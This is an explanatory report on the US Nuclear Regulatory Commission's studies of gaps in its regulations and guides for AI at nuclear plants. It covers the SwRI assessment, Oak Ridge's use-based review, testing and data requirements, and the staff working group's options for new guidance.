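# US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies of gaps in its rules for AI at nuclear facilities

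## How the NRC's rules work and how they were checked for AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear facilities, including power and research reactors and fuel plants, as well as some industrial and medical users of radioactive material. It wrote most of its rules for equipment whose behaviour engineers specify in advance and for trained people who follow written procedures. Software that learns its behaviour from data fits neither category, so in June 2023 the agency began a study of whether its rules were adequate for AI at the facilities it regulates. It gave the work to the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a nonprofit research organisation in Texas.

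The result came out in October 2024 as *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*, the SwRI report for short. SwRI judged the binding regulations mostly flexible enough for AI. It also found potential gaps in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides. A potential gap is a place where guidance conflicts with the use of AI, or where it leaves a reviewer with no way to judge that use. (On the NRC's website AI now goes by the name "super intelligence", or SI, which the agency has used since an executive order of September 29, 2026.)

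### Regulations, guides and the safety case

The NRC reviews how a company proposes to use AI in an activity the agency already regulates, rather than regulating AI itself. The company must show that the activity is safe. An applicant for a reactor licence does this in a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it might suffer and the evidence that its equipment could handle them. *NRC R&D Grants* (Carte, 2024) gives 10 CFR 50.34 (section 50.34 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations) as the basis for the report's contents. NRC staff review the report and question the applicant. In October 2026, the agency finalised a rule that lets applicants also use analyses and test data from demonstrations under the Departments of Energy and War, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026).

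Once a plant is running, its owner can make many changes without asking the NRC first. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out which changes need the NRC's approval.

The NRC's regulations are legally binding. A regulatory guide describes one acceptable way to meet a regulation, and a company may propose another if it can persuade the NRC staff to accept it. Reviewers use a manual called the Standard Review Plan, which lists what to check in each part of an application and what to accept. The manual is part of the NRC's NUREG series, in which the agency prints a notice that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. So neither the guides nor the review plan can forbid anything. In practice, though, a company that departs from them has more to explain and faces more uncertainty, so the wording of a non-binding guide can still deter a company.

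The rules for cooling a reactor core after a pipe break show how the layers work together. In 2024, when SwRI finished its review of the rules, 10 CFR 50.46 required a light-water reactor to have an emergency core cooling system. It also required the company to calculate, with an acceptable model, that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay at or below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) after a break. Regulatory Guide 1.157 describes one kind of calculation the staff will accept, which uses a realistic model and estimates its uncertainty. Section 15.6.5 of the Standard Review Plan describes what the reviewer should look for in the results. The company puts the calculation in its safety analysis report and must inform the NRC if it later finds an error in the model.

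To replace the physics model with a neural network trained on simulations, the company would need an exemption or a new rule. Emergency core cooling is one of the few areas where the regulations themselves call for a physics-based model, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine that published a detailed summary of the SwRI report. If only the guide called for one, the company could argue for its own method.

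### Why the NRC looked at AI

The NRC started asking plant owners and vendors about their AI plans in fiscal year 2021, through a public call for comments and a series of workshops. Afterwards, it expected to receive licence applications involving AI within a few years. In May 2023 it published its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261), which covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Under the first of the plan's five goals, readiness for regulatory decisions, the agency committed to assessing its existing rules.

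NUREG-2261 also contains a scale of AI and autonomy. The NRC calls the levels "notional" and used them as a starting point for discussion at a September 2023 workshop.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People | Nothing |
| 1: Insight | People, with a machine's assistance | Optimises, offers operational guidance or automates business processes, with no effect on plant safety, security or control |
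| 2: Collaboration | People, with a machine's recommendations | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person vets them and carries them out |
| 3: Operation | The machine, under human supervision | Makes decisions and conducts operations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The machine alone | Operates, controls and adapts with no human intervention or oversight, in ways that could affect safety, security or control |

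Higher levels may call for closer scrutiny because they rely less on a person to catch mistakes. But the scale combines two different measures. Levels 1 and 2 differ mainly in whether the AI could affect safety at all, while the levels from 2 upwards differ mainly in how much a person still decides. A Level 2 tool that advises on a vital safety system could therefore matter more than a Level 3 tool that runs something minor.

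The NRC also distinguishes autonomy from automation, which nuclear plants have had for decades. A reactor protection system acts by itself when a measurement crosses a limit, but engineers chose both the limit and the action. In an autonomous system, as the plan defines it, training on data determines both. Rules that accommodate automatic shutdown therefore do not necessarily accommodate AI.

In 2026 nearly all of the 94 US reactors had an offer to bring AI into their operations, and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Plants use it mainly to help staff search technical and regulatory records, look up past events at other plants, plan maintenance and forecast how close the reactor core will run to its limits. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*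 (2026) describes an assistant that the California company Atomic Canyon launched across the fleet in August. It answers plain-language questions using sources that include the NRC's regulatory guides, and its early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Burkett (2025), in *AI at work*, reports that employees at Southern Nuclear, another operator, have built their own tools for maintenance, operations and safety work.

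Some tools deal more directly with the reactor. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* describes a program that Blue Wave AI Labs developed with Constellation and Southern Nuclear to forecast boiling water reactors' thermal limits, which restrict how hard operators may run the fuel. None of these tools runs a plant. Under the definitions in NUREG-2261, a document assistant would normally be Level 1, while a forecast that operators act on might be Level 2.

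### How SwRI searched the rulebook

The assignment is Task 1.1 in the NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. The contractor was to assess whether the existing rules and guidance suited the licensing and oversight of AI, so that the NRC could decide which regulations, guides or inspection procedures to write or update. The agency wanted a draft by March 2024 and a final version by the end of September, and the report appeared only slightly late. The plan lists one concern, that few contractors knew both AI and the NRC's rules well. This was reasonable, because SwRI's method depends heavily on the judgement of the people reading the rules.

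SwRI reviewed the guides before the regulations, even though only the regulations are binding, because guides are "frequently more detailed than regulations", as SwRI put it in a phrase quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. A regulation may require only that a plant test a certain piece of equipment. The matching guide specifies how often and by what method, and implies who does the test. Conflicts with AI tend to be in these details.

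The analysts asked three questions about the guides:

1. Can a plant use AI within the scope of the guide?
2. Is the guide flexible enough to allow that use?
3. Does the guide give adequate guidance for evaluating it?

Two invented cases show how the questions work. In the first, a guide calls for a technician to read a gauge every month and record the value. A model that monitors the sensor continuously could do the same job, so AI falls within the scope, but the guide does poorly on flexibility because its wording assumes a technician. In the second, a guide on a safety calculation leaves the method open, so a neural network is allowed. However, the guide does poorly on adequacy because it gives the reviewer no basis for deciding whether the network's training data covered enough accident conditions.

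Making a rule more flexible tends to make it less adequate, because general wording leaves room for new technology but gives reviewers little help in assessing it. Detailed wording helps reviewers more but leaves less room. A finding that the rules are "flexible" therefore doesn't show that they are adequate, and SwRI was right to ask about adequacy separately.

SwRI sorted the potential gaps into eight categories, from implied manual actions to operator training, and used them to look for potential conflicts in the regulations. NRC staff presented the findings at a public workshop on September 17, 2024. Around 430 people from 12 countries took part (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*).

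### What 71 guides amounts to

The figure of 71 guides is solid, since it appears in both the trade magazine's summary and slides by Dennis (2025), *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, from the NRC's research office. The total number of guides is a little less certain. The NRC says on its website that there are "more than 500". Han, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *International Regulatory Frameworks for AI in Nuclear Power Plants*, a South Korean conference paper that cites the SwRI report, count 517 across ten divisions. That is consistent with the NRC's figure, but only the Korean paper gives an exact number. If the total is 517, SwRI found potential gaps in about 14% of the guides.

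The NRC describes its framework as generally sufficient to accommodate AI. However, the total behind the 14% figure includes guides from all ten of the NRC's divisions, which cover power reactors but also subjects such as transportation, consumer products, and antitrust and financial review. Some of those guides would never have had much to do with AI at a plant. Among guides where AI could plausibly matter, the share with potential gaps must be higher than 14%, though the published totals don't show how much higher. In the count of 71, a guide that needs a clarifying sentence also counts the same as one that leaves a reviewer with no way to assess a safety calculation.

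There is no comparable number for the regulations, but Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who also wrote the slides, said in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that they "are fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence".

### Starting from the use instead

A year before the SwRI report, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee studied the same problem in the opposite order. They first surveyed what AI might do at a nuclear plant, from design and construction to diagnostics, maintenance and control, and then asked which requirements would apply (*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

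The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy, the arm of the Department of Energy that funds early-stage energy technology, provided at least part of the report's funding. The report was a milestone in a project on operating and maintaining advanced reactors, and it covered the regulatory implications of AI-enabled predictive maintenance. The sponsor therefore had an interest in getting the technology into use and wanted to know what obstacles it faced. The NRC wanted to be ready to review whatever it received.

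Oak Ridge argues that although the NRC's rules do not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, AI in a plant must meet the existing requirements for instrumentation and control (the sensors, computers and actuators that monitor and run the plant) because it needs a digital platform. Their strictness depends on what the AI does. The NRC's licensing process sorts equipment into nonsafety, important to safety, and safety-related (equipment that must work to prevent an accident or limit its consequences). Risk measures such as core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of damaging the reactor core, allow finer grading. The same algorithm could face light requirements as a training aid and strict ones if a plant used it to set technical specifications, the operating limits written into its licence.

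Muhlheim and colleagues at Oak Ridge also favoured filling gaps with guidance over writing new regulations. Their conclusion is fairly weak support for SwRI's verdict on the regulations, even though they were a separate team with a different funder and approach. They concentrated on uses that are not safety-related, where the rules are loosest, and acknowledged that safety-related uses would need further guidance from the NRC.

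Starting from uses ties the requirements to something a company might really install, but the result can be no better than the list of uses. Treating AI as "instrumentation and control" also fits some uses much better than others. It suits a program that reads plant sensors, but it poorly fits the document assistants of 2026 or a neural network that an engineer runs in an office to produce a safety calculation.

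SwRI's method catches cases like these because it covers the guides on calculations and radiation protection as well as those on control systems. However, it only finds problems in the wording. SwRI did not test any AI system, and a guide could raise no concerns under all three questions while a company following it installed a model that failed on unfamiliar data. Working from guides to regulations also makes it easier to overlook a conflict that exists only in a regulation. The NRC describes the scope as regulations and regulatory guides, and does not mention the Standard Review Plan or individual plants' licences, some of whose terms are as binding as regulations.

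In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought might be its most consequential in a generation. If the agency adopts it, staff will have to revisit many of the guides that SwRI read, and the count of 71 will be based partly on documents no longer in use.

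## The gaps found in existing guidance

Many of the 71 guides may soon change, but rewording alone won't fix most of the problems SwRI found in them. Five of SwRI's eight categories concern the role of people, because AI can do work that the guides assign to them. The other three concern evidence, because it is hard to show that a system trained on data will behave as intended.

### Work that guides give to people

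SwRI's "implied manual actions" are tasks, such as reading a gauge every month, for which a guide mentions an operator or technician only in passing. A plant that gave such a task to software would depart from the guide, even if the guide was meant only to ensure that the task was done.

SwRI's category for periodic testing, monitoring and reporting contains more guides than any other, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This is unsurprising, because much of the work at a running plant is routine checking, such as starting a standby diesel generator at set intervals to show that it would work in a power cut. AI could replace some of these tests as well as the technician who does them. If a model tracked the generator's temperature and vibration continuously, the owner might want to run the test less often. But the model would only infer that the generator would start, whereas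 a test shows that it does. If the NRC changed "technician" to "technician or software", it would settle who may do the check, but it would still have to decide when an inference can replace a test.

Other guides describe how to keep a control room habitable in normal operation and in accidents, with clean air, enough oxygen and low radiation. These measures generally protect the room's equipment too. If AI ran the plant and nobody sat in the control room, the guidance might have to focus on the equipment, which needs cooling but not oxygen.

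The habitability gap matters little for today's plants, which all have operators, but more for new designs. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* covers concepts up to fully autonomous operation. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, suggests that full autonomy might be acceptable for a reactor in space or at a remote underground site, but expects that ordinary industrial plants will still need some human oversight.

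The gap in radiation safety is more immediate, because language models can already do some of the work. A digital adviser could keep track of federal and state rules and monitoring programmes, recommend actions and write reports. However, the guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. Because this reflects the NRC's underlying requirements, the agency can't close the gap just by editing the guides. A company could avoid the conflict by having a professional check and sign whatever the software produces, but this protects people only if the professional checks carefully, and people tend to check a tool less carefully the longer it goes without a mistake.

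SwRI's last category in this group is training and human factors engineering, the design of equipment and procedures around what people can reliably do. NRC staff list it under "miscellaneous". SwRI asked whether training at a plant where AI has taken over some of the operators' work should cover only the controls that people still operate, and whether the AI should have a switch for handing control back to the operators in special circumstances.

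The two questions depend on each other because operators who may have to take over a control need training on it, even if the AI normally handles it. They will also have had little practice using it. Bye asks whether people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will be able to step in at all.

A handover switch also doesn't settle when an operator should use it. The plant could let the operator take over at any time, make the AI hand over when it meets conditions it can't handle, or set fixed limits in advance. Fixed limits are the easiest to test and to train for. If the AI hands over only when it is failing, the operator takes over at the most confusing moment. Under any of these arrangements, everyone must know who is in charge. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next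 generation* warns that unclear responsibilities in teams that run reactors remotely can cause hesitation or conflicting actions at critical moments. The same could easily happen between an operator and an AI system.

### Evidence that a system works

Eskins (2024), in *Some issues in the Assurability of safety-critical digital systems*, defines assurance as a claim supported by sound, valid evidence under stated conditions and assumptions. Eskins is a computer engineer at the NRC, but the definition is not official. It fits the remaining three categories well because, in each, a company may be allowed to use AI but not know what evidence the NRC would accept.

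SwRI uses the term "special computations" for calculations where AI could help, particularly if a database already exists to train it on. A company might run a slow simulation of heat moving through reactor fuel thousands of times, train a neural network on the results, and then use the network in place of the simulation. Speed is a large part of the appeal, and Han and colleagues cite models up to 100,000 times faster than the original tools. SwRI judged that the guides in this category generally gave too little help in evaluating such a calculation.

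The guides on preoperational and initial testing recommend which systems a plant should test before it starts up. They may list pumps, valves and alarms but not an AI system that helps control them. SwRI expected a plant to test any AI in a safety system fully, including how it behaves when the software malfunctions. It also wanted thorough cybersecurity testing of all AI systems, including those with no safety role. If a model keeps learning from new data, the plant will later rely on a version that nobody tested before start-up.

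SwRI was least worried about guides on software for safety-related applications, which cover tasks such as developing, controlling and buying the program for a protection system. It found these guides adequate for AI as well as for other software, although they might need complementary guidance. This judgement is partly reasonable, because a trained network is still a program, and a plant can control its versions and restrict who may change it. But a neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, so an engineer can't trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, as they can in ordinary software. A reviewer could read all the code without learning how the network will respond to a falling water level.

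### What data and tests can show

Since reading the code reveals so little, the reviewer has to look closely at the data. SwRI raised concerns about the quantity and quality of the data, and about whether they represent the range of conditions and states the system will meet. Plentiful, accurate data can still fail to represent that range. Ten years of accurate readings, taken every second, would give a model hundreds of millions of examples, but if the reactor ran steadily at full power for nearly all of that time, the model would learn almost nothing about other conditions.

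Developers usually set some data aside, train the model on the rest, and compare its errors on the two sets. If the errors are similar, the model has probably learned a pattern that holds beyond its training examples instead of memorising them. Nuclear Engineering International describes this approach as standard, but SwRI wanted AI practitioners to recommend further methods.

The study was right to ask for more than a test on held-out data. These data normally come from the same plant and period as the training data, so a condition missing from one set will probably be missing from both. Sensor readings taken a second apart are also nearly identical. If the developer divides them at random, the test will contain near-copies of the training data and make the model look more accurate than it is. Holding out a whole year or a whole plant makes the test harder and more informative. The average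 error can also be small even if the model is badly wrong in the few cases that matter most.

Showing that an AI system is highly reliable can take thousands of tests. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the system to work. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the system's chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 tests. The company can therefore make its claim after about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the system fails once, the company needs about 4,700 tests in total.

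The tests must also be independent and representative, which is harder to achieve than the required number. Three thousand readings from a single pump failure are closer to one test. If 2,970 of the tests come from normal operation and 30 from a rare type of accident, the company learns little about the accident, because 30 successes in a row show only that the failure rate there is below about 1 in 10. If each of the 94 US reactors had one relevant event a year, collecting 3,000 real events would take about 32 years, and the plants would have to be similar enough for their events to be counted together.

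Simulators can supply more cases, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy, which may be lowest in rare conditions. Nuclear process control also requires failure rates far below 1 in 1,000, at around one in a million according to Bye. Demonstrating that rate per demand by testing alone would take about 3 million tests.

AI should not have to meet a standard of proof that conventional equipment doesn't meet. For conventional equipment, engineers combine tests with knowledge of how a device works, and they install backups. If two devices each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together about once in a million demands. Both approaches are harder with AI, because engineers know less about why a model gives a particular answer, and two models trained on the same data may well fail on the same unfamiliar case.

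### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Testing can't rule out every error, and SwRI concluded that anomalous outputs are always possible. For example, a language model might cite a regulation that doesn't exist, or a monitoring model might report the wrong temperature. Conventional fail-safe design mostly handles failures that engineers can anticipate, such as a loss of power, by moving the equipment to a safe state. But an AI system can fail while appearing to work normally. SwRI therefore wanted designs that actively detect unfamiliar inputs and anomalous outputs, and that correct errors or stop them from spreading.

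A model that predicts the temperature of a pump bearing might be trained on data from a reactor at 90% to 100% power. If the reactor drops to 40%, a check on the inputs should mark the prediction as unreliable. A separate check on the outputs should reject any physically impossible temperature, whatever the inputs. The system should then keep the rejected value out of the maintenance scheduling program, and staff should go back to using the pump's ordinary alarm.

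These checks also have limits. They can miss a new combination of readings that are each normal, or a wrong temperature that is plausible. A very sensitive check will reject so many good predictions that staff may start to ignore it, while a less sensitive one will miss some bad predictions. Most readings in a severe accident will be unfamiliar, so a check that works properly will often signal that the plant should stop relying on the model when mistakes could do the most harm.

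The design therefore works best for AI that a plant can do without. Bye gives the example of a learning program that controls the level in a tank. If engineers restrict its inputs and outputs and back it up with a separate safety system, they can base the safety claim largely on that system. Using AI as the last line of defence is much harder to justify.

Explainability, the ability to explain an AI system's output in terms a person can follow, is not one of SwRI's eight categories. Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the report doesn't mention it either, and concentrates on data, testing, documentation and fail-safe design. SwRI may still have discussed it briefly, since a summary could easily leave that out. In February 2025, Nextgov reported that the NRC's Matt Dennis said "it gets a little more nuanced" to verify explainability and interpretability against the regulatory standards,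 but he didn't present this as an SwRI finding.

Making explainability secondary is defensible if it means fully explaining how a network works internally. Bye doubts that anyone can do this, and thinks it more useful to give the reasons for a conclusion to the person who has to act on it. An operator with two minutes to accept or reject a diagnosis needs much more explanation than an engineer with a week to investigate a pump warning, who may need little because she can inspect the pump. But a clear explanation can still be wrong, so it can't replace the tests.

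### What the regulations allow

SwRI found that most regulations require an action without specifying that a person must do it. Most also leave the method of calculation open, so a company may use AI. SwRI found potential conflicts mainly in regulations that explicitly or implicitly involve human action, such as the requirements behind the radiation safety guides.

For calculations, SwRI found exceptions in two areas, emergency core cooling and fracture toughness. It interpreted the regulations in these areas as calling for physics-based models with special attributes.

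As of July 2026, the core cooling rule (10 CFR 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems*) gives a company two options. It can use a model that "realistically describes the behavior of the reactor system", compare the model with experiments and account for its uncertainty, or it can build a model with the features listed in an appendix to the regulations. The rule does not contain the phrase "physics-based", so a company might try to argue that a neural network meets the realistic-model test and needs no exemption. It would have to show that the network describes the reactor's behaviour, including in conditions for which experiments are scarce.

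Although the same rule is among the least favorable to AI, it is clearer than most about how a reviewer should judge it. The company must compare its model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty, and estimate the effect of any change to the model. Retraining a network would presumably count as a change. If changes or errors shift the calculated peak temperature of the fuel's metal tubes by more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit (28 degrees Celsius), the company must report this within 30 days.

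The fracture toughness rules address how neutrons from the core make a reactor's steel vessel more brittle over the years. A brittle vessel could crack if cold water suddenly cooled it while it was under pressure. One of these rules, 10 CFR 50.61a, *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*, gives owners of older pressurised water reactors another way to show that the vessel is still tough enough. It sets out the equations they must normally use. The inputs include the steel's copper, nickel, manganese and phosphorus content, its exposure to neutrons and the temperature of the water.

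This barrier is stricter than the one for core cooling. A neural network trained on measurements of irradiated steel might predict brittleness better than the equations, but the owner would still have to use the equations. There is a narrow exception: if measurements from the plant's own steel don't fit the equations closely enough, the owner must propose different values and get the NRC's approval.

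SwRI's finding applies to the regulations as they stood in 2024. It doesn't cover the new framework for licensing reactors that the NRC published in March 2026, its first comprehensive overhaul since 1989, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*.

### Whether the framework is "generally sufficient"

There is a good case for the NRC's conclusion that its framework is "generally sufficient to accommodate AI". Few regulations hinder the use of AI, and a plant must meet the same safety requirements whatever technology it uses. Bye supports this approach and argues that the requirements for checking a system shouldn't depend on what is inside it. Dennis has called existing safety and engineering principles "a perfect starting point" for companies that want to use AI soon.

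But flexible rules can still be inadequate. SwRI has much stronger evidence that the framework permits AI than that reviewers could judge it. Even where a regulation allows a neural network, the company has to decide how many tests to run, which plant conditions to include and how to handle conditions for which it has no data. The reviewer then has to decide whether that was enough. In slides from September 2025, Dennis acknowledged that without guidance both sides have difficulty assessing whether a submission is complete. Two reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and a cautious company might decide not to apply.

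Outside standards don't yet fill the gap. SwRI found that none was widely accepted and that it was difficult to derive practical guidance from them. They typically cover ethics, safety and transparency.

The NRC's existing safety rules apply to AI in the activities it regulates. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) therefore overstates the gap for those activities when it describes the industry's adoption of AI as rapid and "largely in the absence of any frameworks or processes of governance". The description is more accurate for methods of evaluating AI.

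How much these gaps matter depends on how the AI is used. The existing framework may well be enough for a tool that drafts a report or warns of a worn pump, because a person can check the result and other equipment still protects the plant. When AI performs a safety function itself, or replaces a calculation on which the safety case depends, the evidence has to come mainly from the AI system. SwRI found the guidance weakest on that kind of calculation.

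## What was recommended and how NRC staff responded

The problems with evidence are much the same whether AI tracks a diesel generator or calculates the temperature of reactor fuel. SwRI therefore proposed general guidance instead of a separate fix for each of the 71 guides. Dennis listed its six recommendations at a public workshop in September 2025:

1. Develop guidance on data quality for AI and machine learning.
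2. Develop guidance on systematic testing and documentation that covers rare events.
3. Develop guidance on fail-safe design and detection in safety systems.
4. Develop guidance on testing and documentation for computations and predictions.
5. Examine the work of other federal agencies.
6. Run a pilot programme to evaluate AI that the nuclear industry is likely to use.

All the proposed guidance concerns evidence, but five of SwRI's eight gap categories concern the role of people. Better evidence would help with some of those, since the NRC could more easily accept software in place of a technician if it knew the software worked. But no recommendation directly addresses which tasks only a certified professional may do, or how to train operators who rarely touch the controls.

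Lamb names the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible examples for the NRC to follow. The FDA has already dealt with one problem the NRC faces: a model may change after approval. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can describe future changes in its application, along with how it will test them. If the FDA agrees, the maker can make those changes without applying again. A similar arrangement might suit a plant that retrains a monitoring model every year. The FDA's experience would help less with rare events, because there are far fewer reactor accidents than patient records to learn from.

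### Why SwRI preferred a few general guides

SwRI thought writing new guides on shared issues might be more practical than adding statements about AI to the existing ones, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Dennis's examples of such issues are developing software that contains AI and using AI in special computations.

A general guide makes sense for the problems with evidence. If the NRC instead added a passage on representative training data to dozens of guides, it would have to draft and consult on each revision, and repeat the work whenever testing methods improved. With a general guide, it would need to change only one document. The guide would also cover uses of AI that nobody had thought of when SwRI reviewed the rules.

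However, a general guide can't specify how much data is enough for a particular pump or fuel calculation. It also leaves the wording of existing guides unchanged. If one guide allows continuous monitoring by software and another is still written as if a technician takes the reading, a company has to work out which applies. SwRI recognised part of this problem and said existing guides and software standards might also need to be extended to reflect the special features of AI.

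The NRC often revises its guides, so it could correct the old wording gradually. *NRC Documents for Comment* (2026), a copy of an agency list on the website of the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, includes a draft guide on using and testing safety-related diesel generators. Changing a sentence about who does a test would add little work to a revision already under way.

Adopting someone else's standard would save even more work. The NRC often does this for conventional equipment, using regulatory guides to endorse technical standards agreed on by committees of engineers. SwRI didn't think this would work yet for AI. The standards that existed in 2024 mostly gave developers, users and regulators a common framework for comparing systems. Such standards specify that a system should be transparent and safe, but not how many simulated pipe breaks a neural network must handle correctly.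 According to Dennis's slides, standards from professional societies "do not readily address" the gaps either.

In February 2025, Dennis said that "there's not a huge amount of consensus standards", Nextgov reported, but he thought that identifying priorities could help standards bodies write them. The NRC therefore can't just wait for standards, because the committees that write them need to know what regulators want.

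### The working group's nine options

The NRC set up a staff working group to consider SwRI's recommendations. The group could propose acting on them or suggest how to treat them in later versions of the agency's AI project plan. It discussed nine options and preferred five, which the table lists from simplest to most complex.

| Preferred option | What it does | How much weight it carries |
|---|---|---|
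| Staff desk guide | Gives NRC staff practical help with a task, such as an inspection | An internal aid, which a company can't rely on |
| Research information letter | Passes findings from the NRC's research office to the staff who license and inspect plants | Informs their decisions but doesn't set a position |
| Interim staff guidance | Tells reviewers how to handle an issue that the Standard Review Plan omits or leaves unclear | Not binding, but shows companies what reviewers will look for |
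| NUREG report | Varies, as the series includes research reports, plans and the Standard Review Plan | Depends on the report |
| Universal AI regulatory guide | Would describe an acceptable way to justify many uses of AI | Not binding, but a company that followed it could expect the staff to accept its method |

The simpler documents are mainly for NRC staff. For example, the NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) would help staff review risk assessments and supplement their existing guidance. A regulatory guide gives companies more to rely on. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* describes Regulatory Guide 1.261, from June 2026, which covers how to evaluate changes to a plant according to their risk.

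Dennis said that staff could largely produce a desk guide themselves, while the more complex documents might need outside help. The desk guide would therefore be the quickest option, but it would do the least for a company trying to decide, two years before it applies, what data to collect.

The group's four less desirable options were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on consensus standards, changing nothing, and starting a new rulemaking. The only reason Dennis gave for ranking them last was the known uses of AI and the maturity of the technology in the nuclear sector.

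That reason is strongest against rulemaking. A regulation is binding and hard to change, so the NRC would risk locking in requirements before it had seen many real applications. Rulemaking can also be slow. The reactor licensing framework that Congress ordered in January 2019 took until March 2026. But even with good new guidance, only a change to the regulations could remove, for every plant, the barriers in the rules on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness.

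A similar objection applies to revising guides one by one, because staff would have to guess how companies might use AI under dozens of guides, including some for which nobody has proposed a use. The group also had SwRI's finding that consensus standards didn't fill the gaps.

The NRC's own working group ranked "change nothing" low. It saw a need for new guidance, though not for new regulations. The NRC, however, tells the public that its framework is generally sufficient, which could suggest that it needs no new guidance.

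### One general guide or several specific ones

In early 2025 the NRC was considering whether it needed one central guide to AI for both its own staff and licence applicants. By September, the working group had kept this as an option but recommended that each subject area choose the type of document that suited it. Dennis said a desk guide might help inspectors but would be of no use for developing a plant's cybersecurity plan.

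Staff would work in phases, first identifying areas where AI will affect regulated activities, such as online monitoring of equipment or cybersecurity, and writing guidance for those. Staff in other areas would learn from the results before choosing their own documents. Two national laboratories prepared and evaluated a sample AI submission in a mock review, and the group expected a research information letter on that review to describe ways of evaluating various uses of AI. This is the closest part of the group's plan to the pilot that SwRI recommended.

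The working group organised its proposed guidance by how AI is used, rather than by the kind of evidence a company needs, as SwRI had done. The group's approach is faster because the NRC can publish advice on monitoring pumps without first settling how to test a neural network that calculates fuel temperatures. Muhlheim and colleagues found that the requirements in the NRC's regulations depend on how a plant uses the AI, so the group's approach also fits those regulations.

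The main risk of separate guidance is inconsistency. At the September 2024 workshop, NRC staff described research with Purdue University on using machine learning to classify a system's state and identify possible cyberattacks. A maintenance model might analyse some of the same sensor readings to find a worn pump. If different groups of staff wrote the guidance for these two uses, one might require tests on data from a different plant while the other accepted a random sample from the same plant. A company that built one model for both uses would have to satisfy both groups, and the less demanding group might approve a model that the other would reject for good reason.

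The first guidance could also have too much influence if staff in other subject areas copy it because nothing else is available. Monitoring is a sensible place to start because plants already want to do it and mistakes are usually recoverable. But a test that is adequate for a pump with a separate alarm might be far too weak for a calculation that the safety case depends on.

The phased approach is still the better way to begin, since the NRC has little experience to draw on for a detailed universal guide. It would be safer if the agency first agreed on a short set of common definitions and minimum tests, such as what counts as representative data and when a model should reject an unfamiliar input. Each subject area could then add its own requirements. That would preserve most of what SwRI wanted from general guides without delaying the first subject-specific guides. The working group's slides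 are compatible with this but don't propose it.

### What industry and critics want

At the 2024 workshop, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, called for a flexible framework that would encourage innovation while ensuring safety and transparency. Industry participants also asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and the NRC could work together on the difficulties of using AI in safety-related applications. These are the hardest uses of AI, and they have the weakest written guidance and the least experience to draw on.

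*Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, a presentation for NEI (Slider and Voelsing, 2025), reports that by September 2025 the industry had hundreds of uses for AI across all plant departments. Many of these help staff find information. A long universal guide would be excessive for most of these tools, which is another reason to start with specific uses that affect safety.

The working group asked companies whether they would prefer the NRC to write the guidance or the industry to lead. The industry has led before, on a guideline for digital upgrades that the NRC endorsed in 2002. Companies know their equipment and can often write practical guidance quickly. But they would be proposing the tests their own products have to pass, so the NRC would need enough expertise to reject a weak test. Dennis recommended that, in the meantime, companies meet NRC staff before applying and share draft reports, which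 he said had already proved useful.

In *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion article in Fierce Network, the communications analyst Steve Saunders accuses the NRC of claiming that its existing rules are sufficient while admitting that it has none for AI. The word "unregulated" in the title is wrong, since the existing safety rules also cover AI. Saunders also contrasts the United States with other nuclear countries but doesn't name one that has rules specific to AI. His complaint is more persuasive if it is about guidance, since the working group also thought making no changes was a poor option.

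### What the three regulators agreed

A month before the SwRI report came out, the NRC, Canada's CNSC and Britain's ONR published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). It covers types of AI use, existing safety and security engineering, human and organisational factors, and how to document that a system is safe and secure. The regulators state that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and that each agency would follow its own process to issue either.

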